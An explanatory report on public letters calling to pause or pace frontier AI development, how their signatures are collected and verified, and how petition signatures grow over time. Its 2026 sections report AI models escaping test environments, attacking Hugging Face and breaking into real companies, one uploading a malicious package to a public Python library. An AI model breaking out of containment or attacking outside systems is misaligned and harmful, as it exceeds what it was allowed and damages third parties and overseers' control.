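# How public calls to pause or slow AI development spread and gain signatories

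## What public calls to pause or slow AI have been made?

Since 2023, researchers, employees of AI companies and public figures have signed a series of short public documents about the speed of artificial intelligence (AI) development. In some, the signatories want companies to stop building more powerful systems for a while. In others, they want governments to prepare ways to slow development later, or they warn of a danger without specifying a remedy. The lists range from a few hundred names to more than 100,000 and include Nobel laureates, actors, a British prince and, more recently, many of the people who build AI systems.

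In this report, a call is a public statement asking companies or governments to pause or slow AI development, or to prepare the means to do so. A call's ask is the specific action its signatories request. A pause stops some defined AI development for a time or until a condition is met. Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of development, which may include slowing it. Journalists often treat pausing and pacing as the same thing, which causes most of the confusion about the 2026 calls.

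Nearly all of these documents concern the "frontier", meaning the most capable AI models of the day and the few companies that train them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and some smaller rivals.

### Letters, statements and petitions

An open letter addresses an argument to someone. Its organisers usually collect well-known signatories in private, then publish their names with the text. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is the standard AI example. It contains several paragraphs of reasoning, footnotes to academic work and a long list of tasks for policymakers.

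The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence with no supporting argument, which leaves signatories very little to disagree with. The nonprofit explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and that it wanted a succinct text to help them overcome this difficulty.

Any member of the public can sign a mass petition, and its influence depends more on how many people sign than on who they are. None of the main AI calls is purely a petition, but several have one attached. The Future of Life Institute let any reader sign its 2023 letter through a form below the text. The running total for its *Statement on Superintelligence* includes 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. A total can therefore include both prize-winning scientists and members of the public with no relevant expertise, so 70,000 signatures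 are not necessarily stronger evidence of expert opinion than 400. Most research on how signatures accumulate concerns mass petitions, and lists of invited experts may grow differently.

### The main calls

| Call and date | Organiser | Ask | Who could sign | Headline count | Kind of ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Anyone | More than 1,100 (29 March 2023) | Pause |
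| *Statement on AI Risk*, 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | AI experts and public figures | More than 300 (30 May 2023) | Warning, no measure |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold | Anyone | More than 1,500 (22 October 2025) | Pause until conditions are met |
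| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | A coalition that includes the Future of Life Institute | Keep humans in charge of AI | People and organisations | About 40 organisations (March 2026); number of individuals hidden | Statement of principles |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | Employees of AI companies; the text names no organising body | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 (28 July 2026) | Preparation for pacing |
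| "We Must Pace the Frontier", 12 September 2026 | Dario Amodei, as its author | Outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, global cooperation | Nobody; it is an essay | One author | Pacing |
| Scientists' letter on containment, 13 October 2026 | Press reports name no organising body | Keep models with hacking skills off the internet by default; set up an international standards body | Scientists | Around 400 (13 October 2026) | Safety measure |

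### 2023: a six-month stop and a one-sentence warning

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful language model. The signatories of a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the six months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The signatories wanted to halt only the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general.

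The letter calls for a pause in the plainest sense, specifying what to pause, a minimum length, and a fallback if nobody complies. But what to pause is poorly defined. "More powerful than GPT-4" has no unit, and the letter gives labs no way to tell, before a training run, whether the finished model would exceed that threshold.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the letter on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The institute's own page later showed 31,810. That page is dated 22 March, a week before Fortune's report, possibly because of a failed embargo. In an FAQ on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that someone had shared the text on social media too early and that false names had got onto the list as a result. The pause did not happen, and two and a half years later The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning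 about superintelligence* concluded that the letter had made headlines but had no impact on the pace of the industry.

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter (Los Angeles Times, 2023). Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not ask anyone to slow down, although people often mention it together with the pause letter. Signatories may favour a pause, regulation or more spending on safety research, or may think that the best protection is for a careful company to develop advanced AI first. The heads of three leading AI companies could therefore sign it and go on building. Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing 'Risk of Extinction From AI'* listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis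 of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among more than 300 names on the day of release. The organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

### 2025 and early 2026: red lines, a prohibition and a declaration

In September 2025, more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning things that no developer may do or build. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that the text does not specify the red lines. An agreement could ban some kinds of system, but general progress could continue at full speed within the agreed limits, so this is another related warning rather than a call to pause or slow AI.

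A month later, the Future of Life Institute went further with a statement on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The 2023 letter called for a pause of fixed length, but this prohibition would never end if either condition were never met. The statement is narrower than the 2023 letter in one respect, because it targets a future system and the institute speaks warmly of AI tools. The institute's press release holds out the prospect of a "pro-human AI renaissance".

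The superintelligence statement is a call for a pause because it asks for a stop to a defined kind of development until conditions are met, although nobody can identify the training run that would have to stop first. Headline writers mostly used the word "ban", as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter called it a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a signatory and co-author of the field's leading textbook, disagreed. The Decoder quoted him telling reporters that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His reading fits the first condition, safety, well enough, since a company that could prove its design safe would meet it. It fits the second condition, public consent, poorly, because a perfectly safe superintelligence that most people did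 not want would remain forbidden.

The list was unusually broad. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported over 1,500 signatories at the time, including the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the founder of Virgin, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Bengio and Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. The statement's own page has since shown 71,390 signatures, and a summary on the institute's main site has shown 134,015. Neither count is dated, so the difference may only reflect signatures added between the two readings. The summary also dates the statement's publication to 22 September 2025, a month before the press coverage. Bloomberg's report of 22 October is a more reliable guide to when the public first saw the text.

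*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) differs from the other calls and belongs in their history mainly because so many organisations signed it as organisations. Its backers describe it as "a declaration for keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence", and its front page displays the logos of about 40 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Public Citizen and the campaign group Pause AI. The Future of Life Institute is also an endorser. It lists the declaration with its own open letters, dated 24 March 2026, but hides the number of signatories. In the institute's summary, the coalition wants AI to strengthen human potential, dignity, liberty and communities, and warns against replacing humans and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. A pause might serve these broad aims, and some of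 the endorsing groups certainly want one, but the summary does not call for a stop or specify a date or pace.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the difference between pausing and pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement of their own. The week before, news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

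The newsletter writer thezvi reproduced the letter's full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories argue that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems designing better ones. Capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Governments, industry and society may want more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools exist for slowing everyone together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

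The text does not specify the tools. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, suggested more domestic openness about training runs, internal use of new models and the pace of progress, and then building the capacity for countries to coordinate in ways each side could verify.

"Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, differs from the 2023 call in two ways. A pause stops some work entirely, whereas pacing covers any deliberate choice of speed, from a slight delay between model generations to a full stop. The 2023 signatories also wanted immediate action, while those of 2026 wanted only the ability to act, so a person can sign the new statement in the belief that nobody will ever need to use the tools for slowing development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly reported that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune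 (2026) likewise described tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

Other outlets were less precise. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said the staff were urging the government to slow the pace of development, a stronger request than the one they signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", as if the two were nearly interchangeable.

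Some signatories do want a slowdown and have said so in writing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon become urgent. But Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether or when slower development would be necessary and wanted a plan in case it was. Another OpenAI signatory wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. All of them signed a request for tools, so citing the list as a thousand votes for a slowdown misrepresents signatories such as Ball.

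The companies made the same distinction. In its endorsement, OpenAI placed the need to pace development "at some point in the future", and Anthropic supported developing tools that would give society time to prepare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement was decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft for the situation. He objected in particular that it opened with AI's potential when experts disagree about how likely it is to destroy civilisation.

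The list of signatories had 1,134 entries on the day of publication, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* gave the same total. A day later thezvi gave a count of 1,224, and the programmer Simon Willison gave 1,324 at the start of August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, compared the signatories on the evening of 28 July with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. He estimated that 9.8 per cent of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind division. LinkedIn is a rough source for staff numbers, but the signatories were probably a small minority of the workforce, as these figures suggest, with far more than their share of senior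 people.

### September and October 2026: pacing now, and containment

The word spread quickly to lawmakers with a stronger request. On 4 September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier were "likely the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe. The July signatories had asked the US government to help develop a way to slow AI, whereas the lawmakers asked the companies directly to start working together and agree on a pace.

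Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. Its title resembles that of the statement he had signed in July, but "must" is much stronger than "may need the option." Amodei proposes outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Apart from lacking a list of signatories, the essay is a public call like the others. A chief executive's signature carries a different kind of weight from a thousand employees', and counting him as one signatory would not allow a useful comparison with the other documents.

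The scientists' letter of 13 October 2026 has a narrower subject. It responds to security failures during tests of AI models with hacking skills. The Greek technology site InfoCom describes them in *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in July that two of its models had escaped a restricted test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies, because a testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Meta confirmed a similar breach in August.

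Around 400 scientists from 34 countries signed, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reproduces their three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment at once and begin by "air gapping" them, which means keeping them on machines with no connection to outside networks.
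- An international body should set standards for safer ways of giving such models access to the internet, and should keep a record of containment failures.
- Developers should have to report those failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

The October letter does not call for a pause. A company could follow all three of its recommendations and still train a larger model every month inside a sealed building. Isolation might slow some testing and delay some releases, but only as a by-product. The July statement stops just short of calling for a slowdown, whereas the October letter's signatories want to control where a model can act and do not seek to limit the speed of development. The letter belongs with the related warnings, although unlike the extinction statement, it contains measures that an inspector could check.

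Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports that he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. The signatories partly agree about the engineering failures. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they described some of the breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Unlike him, they expect far more damaging incidents unless the industry changes its methods.

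Reports differ on how many names were on this list. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* gave a news agency's figure of more than 200 for the Tuesday of publication, while CNA reported around 400 for the same day. The dpa-AFX report gave 463, and by 19 October InfoCom reported 499.

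## How are signatures gathered and checked?

Reporters may have given such different totals for the October 2026 letter because people were still signing it, but a published total also depends on how fast the organisers can check names. Most of the gathering and checking happens out of public view, much of it weeks before the launch.

### From a draft to a launch list

A few people usually draft an open letter and show it to colleagues whose signatures they want, some of whom ask for changes. The organisers have to settle the wording before they start collecting signatures widely, because people endorse only the words they have read. If the organisers change a sentence after 300 people have signed, they must either write to all 300 again or publish their names under a text that none of them approved.

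The organisers then approach prominent people privately, one at a time. This lets an invited professor decline without awkwardness, and lets the organisers quietly drop the project if too many decline. The names they gather and publish with the statement form the launch list, which gives journalists a large number of signatories to report on the first day.

The Future of Life Institute personally contacted hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures and had their signatures weeks before it published its 2023 pause letter, according to Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023). The study is an MIT course paper that was not peer reviewed, but Struckman and Kupiec had unusually direct access to the signatories. They emailed 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37 and spoke to 21. They describe the early signatories as "unconsulted", apparently meaning that the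 institute sent them a finished text and asked whether they would sign.

"Pacing the Frontier" involved more negotiation, including with OpenAI. The day after publication, Sam Altman told reporters in Washington that the company had helped to shape the petition's language, Axios reported. It is unclear from his remark which words OpenAI influenced, but its public endorsement should be read as support for a text it had already worked on. OpenAI's involvement also complicates the popular picture of employees appealing to Washington over their bosses' heads.

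*Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, mentioned support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The Decoder wrote that both had helped organise the statement. Neither outlet explained who wrote the first draft, sent the invitations or checked the names.

Gathering more than a thousand signatures is hard to do in secret, and Bloomberg had reported that employees were circulating the petition before it appeared, as Metz and Ghaffary noted in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The organisers seem to have focused on senior employees. thezvi thought so because a far larger share of the best-known people had signed than of employees in general. But senior people may also have signed more readily because a chief scientist is harder to punish than a junior engineer.

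Before the launch, organisers often send the text to journalists under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing until a set hour, so that many articles appear together. Then the page goes live, usually with a form for further signatures. Organisers choose the order of the names. The "Pacing the Frontier" site first showed 20 names, mostly executives, co-founders and well-known researchers, and visitors had to click to see the rest. The list opened with the chief scientists of Thinking Machines and OpenAI, followed by a co-founder of Anthropic. The organisers also invited comments, and by the time the list had grown to 1,171 names, the site carried 76 comments, each made in a personal capacity.

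### Pauling's petition and the scientists' warning of 2017

Scientists gathered signatures in much the same order before the web. In May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs, with help from the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. They mailed copies to colleagues, who passed them around their departments and mailed them back. About 2,000 American scientists signed within a few weeks. Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, then wrote to scientists abroad, and in January 1958 he presented the United Nations with more than 9,000 names from over 40 countries. The total later passed 11,000.

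Two years later, in June 1960, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated Communist influence in the United States, summoned Pauling. Its members were less interested in whether the signatures were real than in who had collected them, and suspected that an organisation must have been behind such a large petition. Pauling was willing to discuss the signatories, whose names he had already given to the United Nations. He would not identify the people who had collected signatures for him, because he feared reprisals against them. He refused again at a second hearing that October, and the subcommittee did not pursue him for contempt.

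The ecologist William Ripple and seven co-authors collected signatures online for "World Scientists' Warning to Humanity: A Second Notice", published in *BioScience* in November 2017. The paper renewed a warning about environmental damage that about 1,700 scientists had signed in 1992. It listed 15,364 people from 184 countries who had signed before publication, more than Pauling had gathered by mail in eight months.

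Faster collection weakened identity checks. Pauling's helpers generally knew the colleagues whose signatures they sent back, which was a decent, if unintended, identity check. A web form has no such check, and signatories of the 2017 warning were self-described scientists. When Ripple and other scientists published a further warning about the climate in 2019, with about 11,000 names, the organisers had to delete a few dozen invalid entries, including one for Mickey Mouse. The deletions came to well under 1 per cent of the list, but opponents of the warning still talked about the Mickey Mouse entry.

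### The false names of March 2023

False names appeared on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter after it leaked early, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said publicly that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with it.

The institute removed false entries and kept accepting signatures, but it stopped displaying new ones while its staff caught up on vetting. It also said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list, which was plausible because most of those people had answered personal invitations weeks before. The false entries were confined to the part of the list that the public had filled in, but a reader who had just seen Xi Jinping's name would not have known where that part began.

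This backlog probably explains why two very different totals have been reported. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, but the institute's own page later showed 31,810. The larger number most likely includes all submissions and the smaller only names that passed the vetting, although Struckman and Kupiec do not give a source for their figure.

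The difference of at least 18,000 names has causes other than forgery. Some people never open the confirmation email, and others mistype their address or sign twice because their name has not appeared. Some genuine signatures may also have stayed in the queue. A journalist who writes "50,000 signatories" about one letter and uses the published total for another is comparing different kinds of counts.

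### What each kind of check can prove

The lightest check is a confirmation email. The signature counts only after the signer clicks a link sent to the address they entered. This stops people from using a stranger's address and makes bulk forgery more laborious. However, someone can still sign under another person's name, because the check only confirms that the signer controls the inbox.

Organisers can link a signature to an outside record of the signer's identity. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* page lets researchers sign through an email link, which works once and expires after 20 minutes, or through ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number and a public profile. A signature made through ORCID carries a badge that links to the profile, where any reader can see the signer's publications. The organisers take the signer's affiliation from the latest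 job or degree listed there. Researchers can enter such details themselves, so the badge is the strongest evidence of identity when the profile has a long publication record, which would be tedious to fake.

Employee letters need a stricter check because their significance depends on where the signers work. Organisers usually send the link to a work email address. Only someone with an account at the company can open it, and the address normally contains the person's name. Contractors and interns may also have accounts, so organisers must decide whether they count as employees. A more serious drawback is that many employers can read their staff's email. This hardly matters if the company has endorsed the letter, but if the letter criticises the company, it may deter the people the organisers most want to hear from.

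Those people can offer other proof of employment, such as a photograph of a staff badge or a payslip. Someone then has to judge whether each document is genuine, which takes longer and leaves more room for error than an automatic email.

Delays build up during human review, as the Center for AI Safety found with its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. Before the launch, the nonprofit had built a system that required signatories to confirm their work email addresses. Some people missed the confirmation message, so staff made it more conspicuous and added a notice to the form telling people to expect it. Staff also had to review submissions individually when they could not confidently match the email address to the person named.

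The center's staff also considered whether each signatory was notable enough to be listed, because they thought the statement would have more authority if every name met a certain standard. This is reasonable for a statement meant to show expert concern. But a graduate student with a working university address could have passed every identity check and still not appeared, so the number of published names does not measure how many people agreed with the statement.

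The wait annoyed some supporters. One, who had been asking others to sign, complained that new names were not appearing and that this was starting to make the organisation look untrustworthy. The same person also commented on the bar for publishing names, saying that although Geoffrey Hinton's signature impresses the public, an academic worried about AI and looking for allies would learn more from seeing which colleagues at their own university had signed. A helper replied that the team was working around the clock, had already added some names and expected to publish the remaining noteworthy ones within days. The supporter thought more volunteers should have been ready for the first rush, since attention would fade quickly.

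### Verified but anonymous

Some organisers check a person's identity and then withhold the name. "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter from February 2026, shows why they might. In it, Google and OpenAI workers urged their employers to refuse the Pentagon permission to use their AI models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, as Anthropic had already done. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quoted the signatories' view that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A verified count from each company helps workers see where others stand, even without names.

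When Engadget reported on the letter, it had over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signatories had given their names publicly, and the organisers had verified that every signatory was a current employee. The organisers came from outside both companies and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. An outsider is a sensible choice to keep the list of anonymous signatories, since a colleague may have to answer to the same management.

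The launch list of "Pacing the Frontier" had 267 anonymous entries, or 23.5 per cent of the total, less than half the proportion in the February letter, perhaps because the July signatories were taking less of a risk. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July statement on the day it came out, whereas the February signatories were telling their employers how to handle a negotiation with the government.

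Anonymous entries in the July list gave an employer, as in "Anonymous — Meta", and the organisers presumably knew who these people were. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) described all 1,134 signatories as identity-checked but did not say how this was done. Readers have to take the organisers' word for the anonymous quarter of the list. The named entries are more reliable because other people can check them. A chief scientist whose name had been falsely added, for example, would probably have objected within hours, as LeCun did in 2023.

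In the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved, a few of the named signatories appear under a single short name, including "Roon", the pseudonym of a well-known OpenAI employee. In a post quoted by thezvi, he said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had thought the pseudonym was "cooler". Many people in the industry know who he is, but a stranger could not confirm the entry from a staff directory.

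Anonymity also leaves the organisers with a confidential file of signatories. Pauling could refuse to name his helpers because the information was mostly in his own head and correspondence, but a database could be hacked or subpoenaed. The safest course is to delete the identifying details once the check is complete. Nobody can then audit the anonymous entries, and the organisers lose their simplest way of noticing that one person has signed twice.

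### Signatures without a denominator

A list of signatories can give a false impression of opinion even if everyone on it is real and verified. The best-known case is the Oregon Petition, which the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private body, began in 1998 to oppose the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to limit greenhouse gases. The institute mailed American scientists a petition card, a letter from former National Academy of Sciences president Frederick Seitz, and an article formatted like one from the academy's journal. The academy publicly dissociated itself from the mailing.

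The organisers eventually claimed more than 31,000 signatories, about 9,000 of them with doctorates. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign, and over ten million Americans have one. The signatories therefore made up roughly 0.3 per cent of the eligible population at most, and few of them worked on the climate.

The quality of the signatures was also doubtful. *Scientific American* tried to trace a random sample of 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate-related fields, and identified 26. Eleven said they still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign it, three did not remember it, five did not reply and one had died. The sample is too small to give precise percentages, but most petitions are checked less thoroughly.

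Project Steve, a parody petition, illustrates the same point. The Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, had published a list of about 100 scientists who were sceptical of Darwinian evolution. In 2003 the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, responded with a statement supporting evolution that only scientists whose first name was Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie, could sign. About 1 per cent of Americans have such a name, so each Steve represents roughly 100 scientists. The list began with 220 Steves, equivalent to about 22,000 signatories, and later passed 1,400. Multiplying by 100 gives only a crude estimate, because the name is more common in some generations than in others, but it indicates how many names the other side could have collected, which the sceptics' list did not.

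Organisers of expert letters could publish the number of people they invited. Readers learn much more about a group's views when 400 of 500 invited researchers sign than when 400 of 20,000 do. Organisers very rarely reveal this number, and Struckman and Kupiec's account of the 2023 letter covers the hundreds who agreed but doesn't count those who declined or never replied.

### Who was on the July 2026 list?

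"Pacing the Frontier" is easier to analyse because its signatories came from a few identifiable workforces. The table combines the launch list with the counts behind Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who signed. The percentages of the launch list are calculated directly from the list.

| Employer | Launch list | Share of launch list | Trask's evening count | Staff on LinkedIn | Trask's share of staff |
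|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47.0% | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29.1% | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 16.8% | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5.5% | not given | not given | not given |
| All others | 18 | 1.6% | not given | not given | not given |

The signatories came from nearly a dozen firms, as Metz and Ghaffary reported, but four firms employed more than 98 per cent of them, and Anthropic alone employed almost half.

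Alongside researchers and engineers, the signatories include a recruiter, a labour economist, several sales staff and a content producer. All were eligible to sign because they worked at a frontier AI company. Some coverage called the whole group "AI researchers", which overstates its technical expertise.

The launch list has about 1.6 times as many signatories from Anthropic as from OpenAI, but Anthropic's share of staff in Trask's figures is almost three times OpenAI's, because OpenAI has nearly twice as many employees on LinkedIn. The ranking is the same using either the launch list or the evening count. With the launch figures, the shares would be 9.6, 3.2 and 1.9 per cent.

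The headcounts are rough because they rely on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. Some people leave an old employer listed for months after changing jobs, and companies that are hiring quickly will have new staff who have not updated their profiles. Contractors may list the company as their employer, while some employees have no profile. Some of these errors raise the headcount and others lower it, so one cannot simply adjust the shares up or down.

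The Google figure has a larger problem, because Trask seems to have divided signatures from across the company by the headcount of one part of it. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so a headcount of 10,219 can only cover its DeepMind division or something close to it, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. The 1.9 per cent figure would therefore be too high for DeepMind. For Google as a whole, 199 signatures would be less than 0.2 per cent.

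Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name. This could count the same person more than once unless he corrected for it, because some entries contain the word "Google" twice and the employers of people who left comments appear again beside their remarks. A few duplicates would hardly change the shares.

The roughly 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff who did not sign, and the larger majorities elsewhere, cannot be counted as opponents. Some may not have been invited, may have been on holiday, or may never sign anything as a rule. Others may feel unqualified to judge, as an accountant might, or want a much stronger demand, as a researcher might. Some were just slow to sign, and about 90 people missing from the launch list had joined it by the next day.

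People who support a statement don't always sign it. Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appears among the senior names at the top of the list. Yet Altman's company had helped with the wording and endorsed the result, and Huxiu noted that Hassabis had proposed an American-led international body two weeks earlier, with the power to slow the whole industry if necessary. Sorting AI employees into supporters and opponents by their signatures would have misclassified both men. Trask's shares are better read as minimum levels of support, since the list doesn't show what non-signers thought.

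## How fast do signatures arrive after publication?

"Pacing the Frontier" came out with 1,134 signatures, and about 90 employees added their names over the next day. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter started with about as many signatures, but its published total later grew to almost 29 times that number. The most detailed evidence on the pace of signing comes from petitions to the British government. The government's website showed a running total for every petition, so researchers could track unsuccessful petitions as well as successful ones.

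### Two studies of British petitions

Until 2011, anyone with a valid email address could start or sign a petition on the website of 10 Downing Street, the British prime minister's office. The government promised an official response to any petition with at least 500 signatures. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street*, recorded the signature totals of 8,326 petitions daily from February 2009 to March 2011.

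Only 534 of these petitions, about 6 per cent, reached 500 signatures. Of those, 230 did so on the day of launch, and half did so within two days. The mean time was 8.4 days because a few took much longer, including 31 that took more than 30 days and five that took more than four months. Petitions stayed open for a year by default, but the typical one stopped growing after 27 days.

Hale and colleagues then looked for features associated with a high final total. An extra 1,000 signatures on the first day was associated with a total roughly 50% higher. The day of the week made no detectable difference. Petitions did slightly better than average when many others launched on the same day, which is surprising if petitions compete for attention.

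The regression shows that a petition with a weak first day tends to end with fewer signatures, but it cannot show that a strong first day causes later growth. First-day signatures are part of the final total, so the two numbers would be related even if later growth were random. A petition that appeals to people on the first day will also probably appeal to them later.

Petitions also grew very unevenly, with almost no change on most days and a jump very occasionally. Hale and colleagues measured this using kurtosis, a statistic that rises when rare extreme values account for much of the variation. The daily changes had a kurtosis of 1,445, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

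The government opened a new site in August 2011 and set much higher targets of 10,000 signatures for an official response and 100,000 to qualify for a parliamentary debate. For *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (2013), Yasseri, Hale and Margetts used a script to record signature totals every hour for 18 months, covering 19,789 petitions and 7.3 million signatures.

Half of the petitions got one signature. A few enormous petitions raised the mean to 369, which was far from typical. About 4 per cent reached 1,000 signatures, 0.7 per cent reached 10,000 and 0.1 per cent reached 100,000. The petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had averaged about 3,000 in their first ten hours.

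The average of 3,000 signatures after ten hours comes from only about 20 petitions (0.1 per cent of 19,789), which Yasseri and colleagues picked out because they had succeeded. It does not show that 3,000 early signatures lead to success, because it leaves out any petitions that also had 3,000 signatures after ten hours and then stalled.

The same figure means that the successful petitions gathered about 97 per cent of their signatures after the first ten hours. Going from 3,000 to 100,000 in the rest of the three months takes average growth of only 0.16 per cent an hour. Yasseri and colleagues plotted the totals on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold rise has the same height, so growth this slow looks almost flat. A petition's early growth can therefore be a good guide to its eventual size even when most of the signatures come later.

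The study later appeared in the journal *EPJ Data Science*, with some 1,800 petitions to the White House added. Yasseri (2017), in *Online movements spread explosively rather than diffusively*, reproduced the published abstract. The British success rates are unchanged there, and the American petitions did better, with 0.7 per cent reaching 100,000 signatures. The abstract is slightly more cautious about timing than the preprint, giving "a day or two" instead of 24 hours for a petition's fate to be "virtually set". Hale, John and colleagues (2018), in *How digital design shapes political participation*, repeated the average of 3,000 signatures in ten hours, also in a peer-reviewed journal.

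### A model of early growth

Yasseri and colleagues explained the pattern with a simple model, in which existing signatures bring in new ones but do so less and less as the hours pass:

N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + μ·r(t))

N(t) is the number of signatures t hours after launch. The petition's appeal, μ, varies by petition. The outreach factor, r(t), is the same for every petition on the site and falls with time. Each existing signature brings in μ·r(t) new ones in the next hour. A petition with an appeal of 2 therefore gains two signatures for each one it already has when r is 1, and one for every five when r is 0.1.

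In this example with invented numbers, two petitions start with 100 signatures each. Petition A has an appeal of 2 and Petition B has an appeal of 1.

| Hours since launch | Outreach factor for the next hour | Petition A (μ = 2) | Petition B (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 300 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 600 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 900 | 375 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1,080 | 413 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,188 | 433 |

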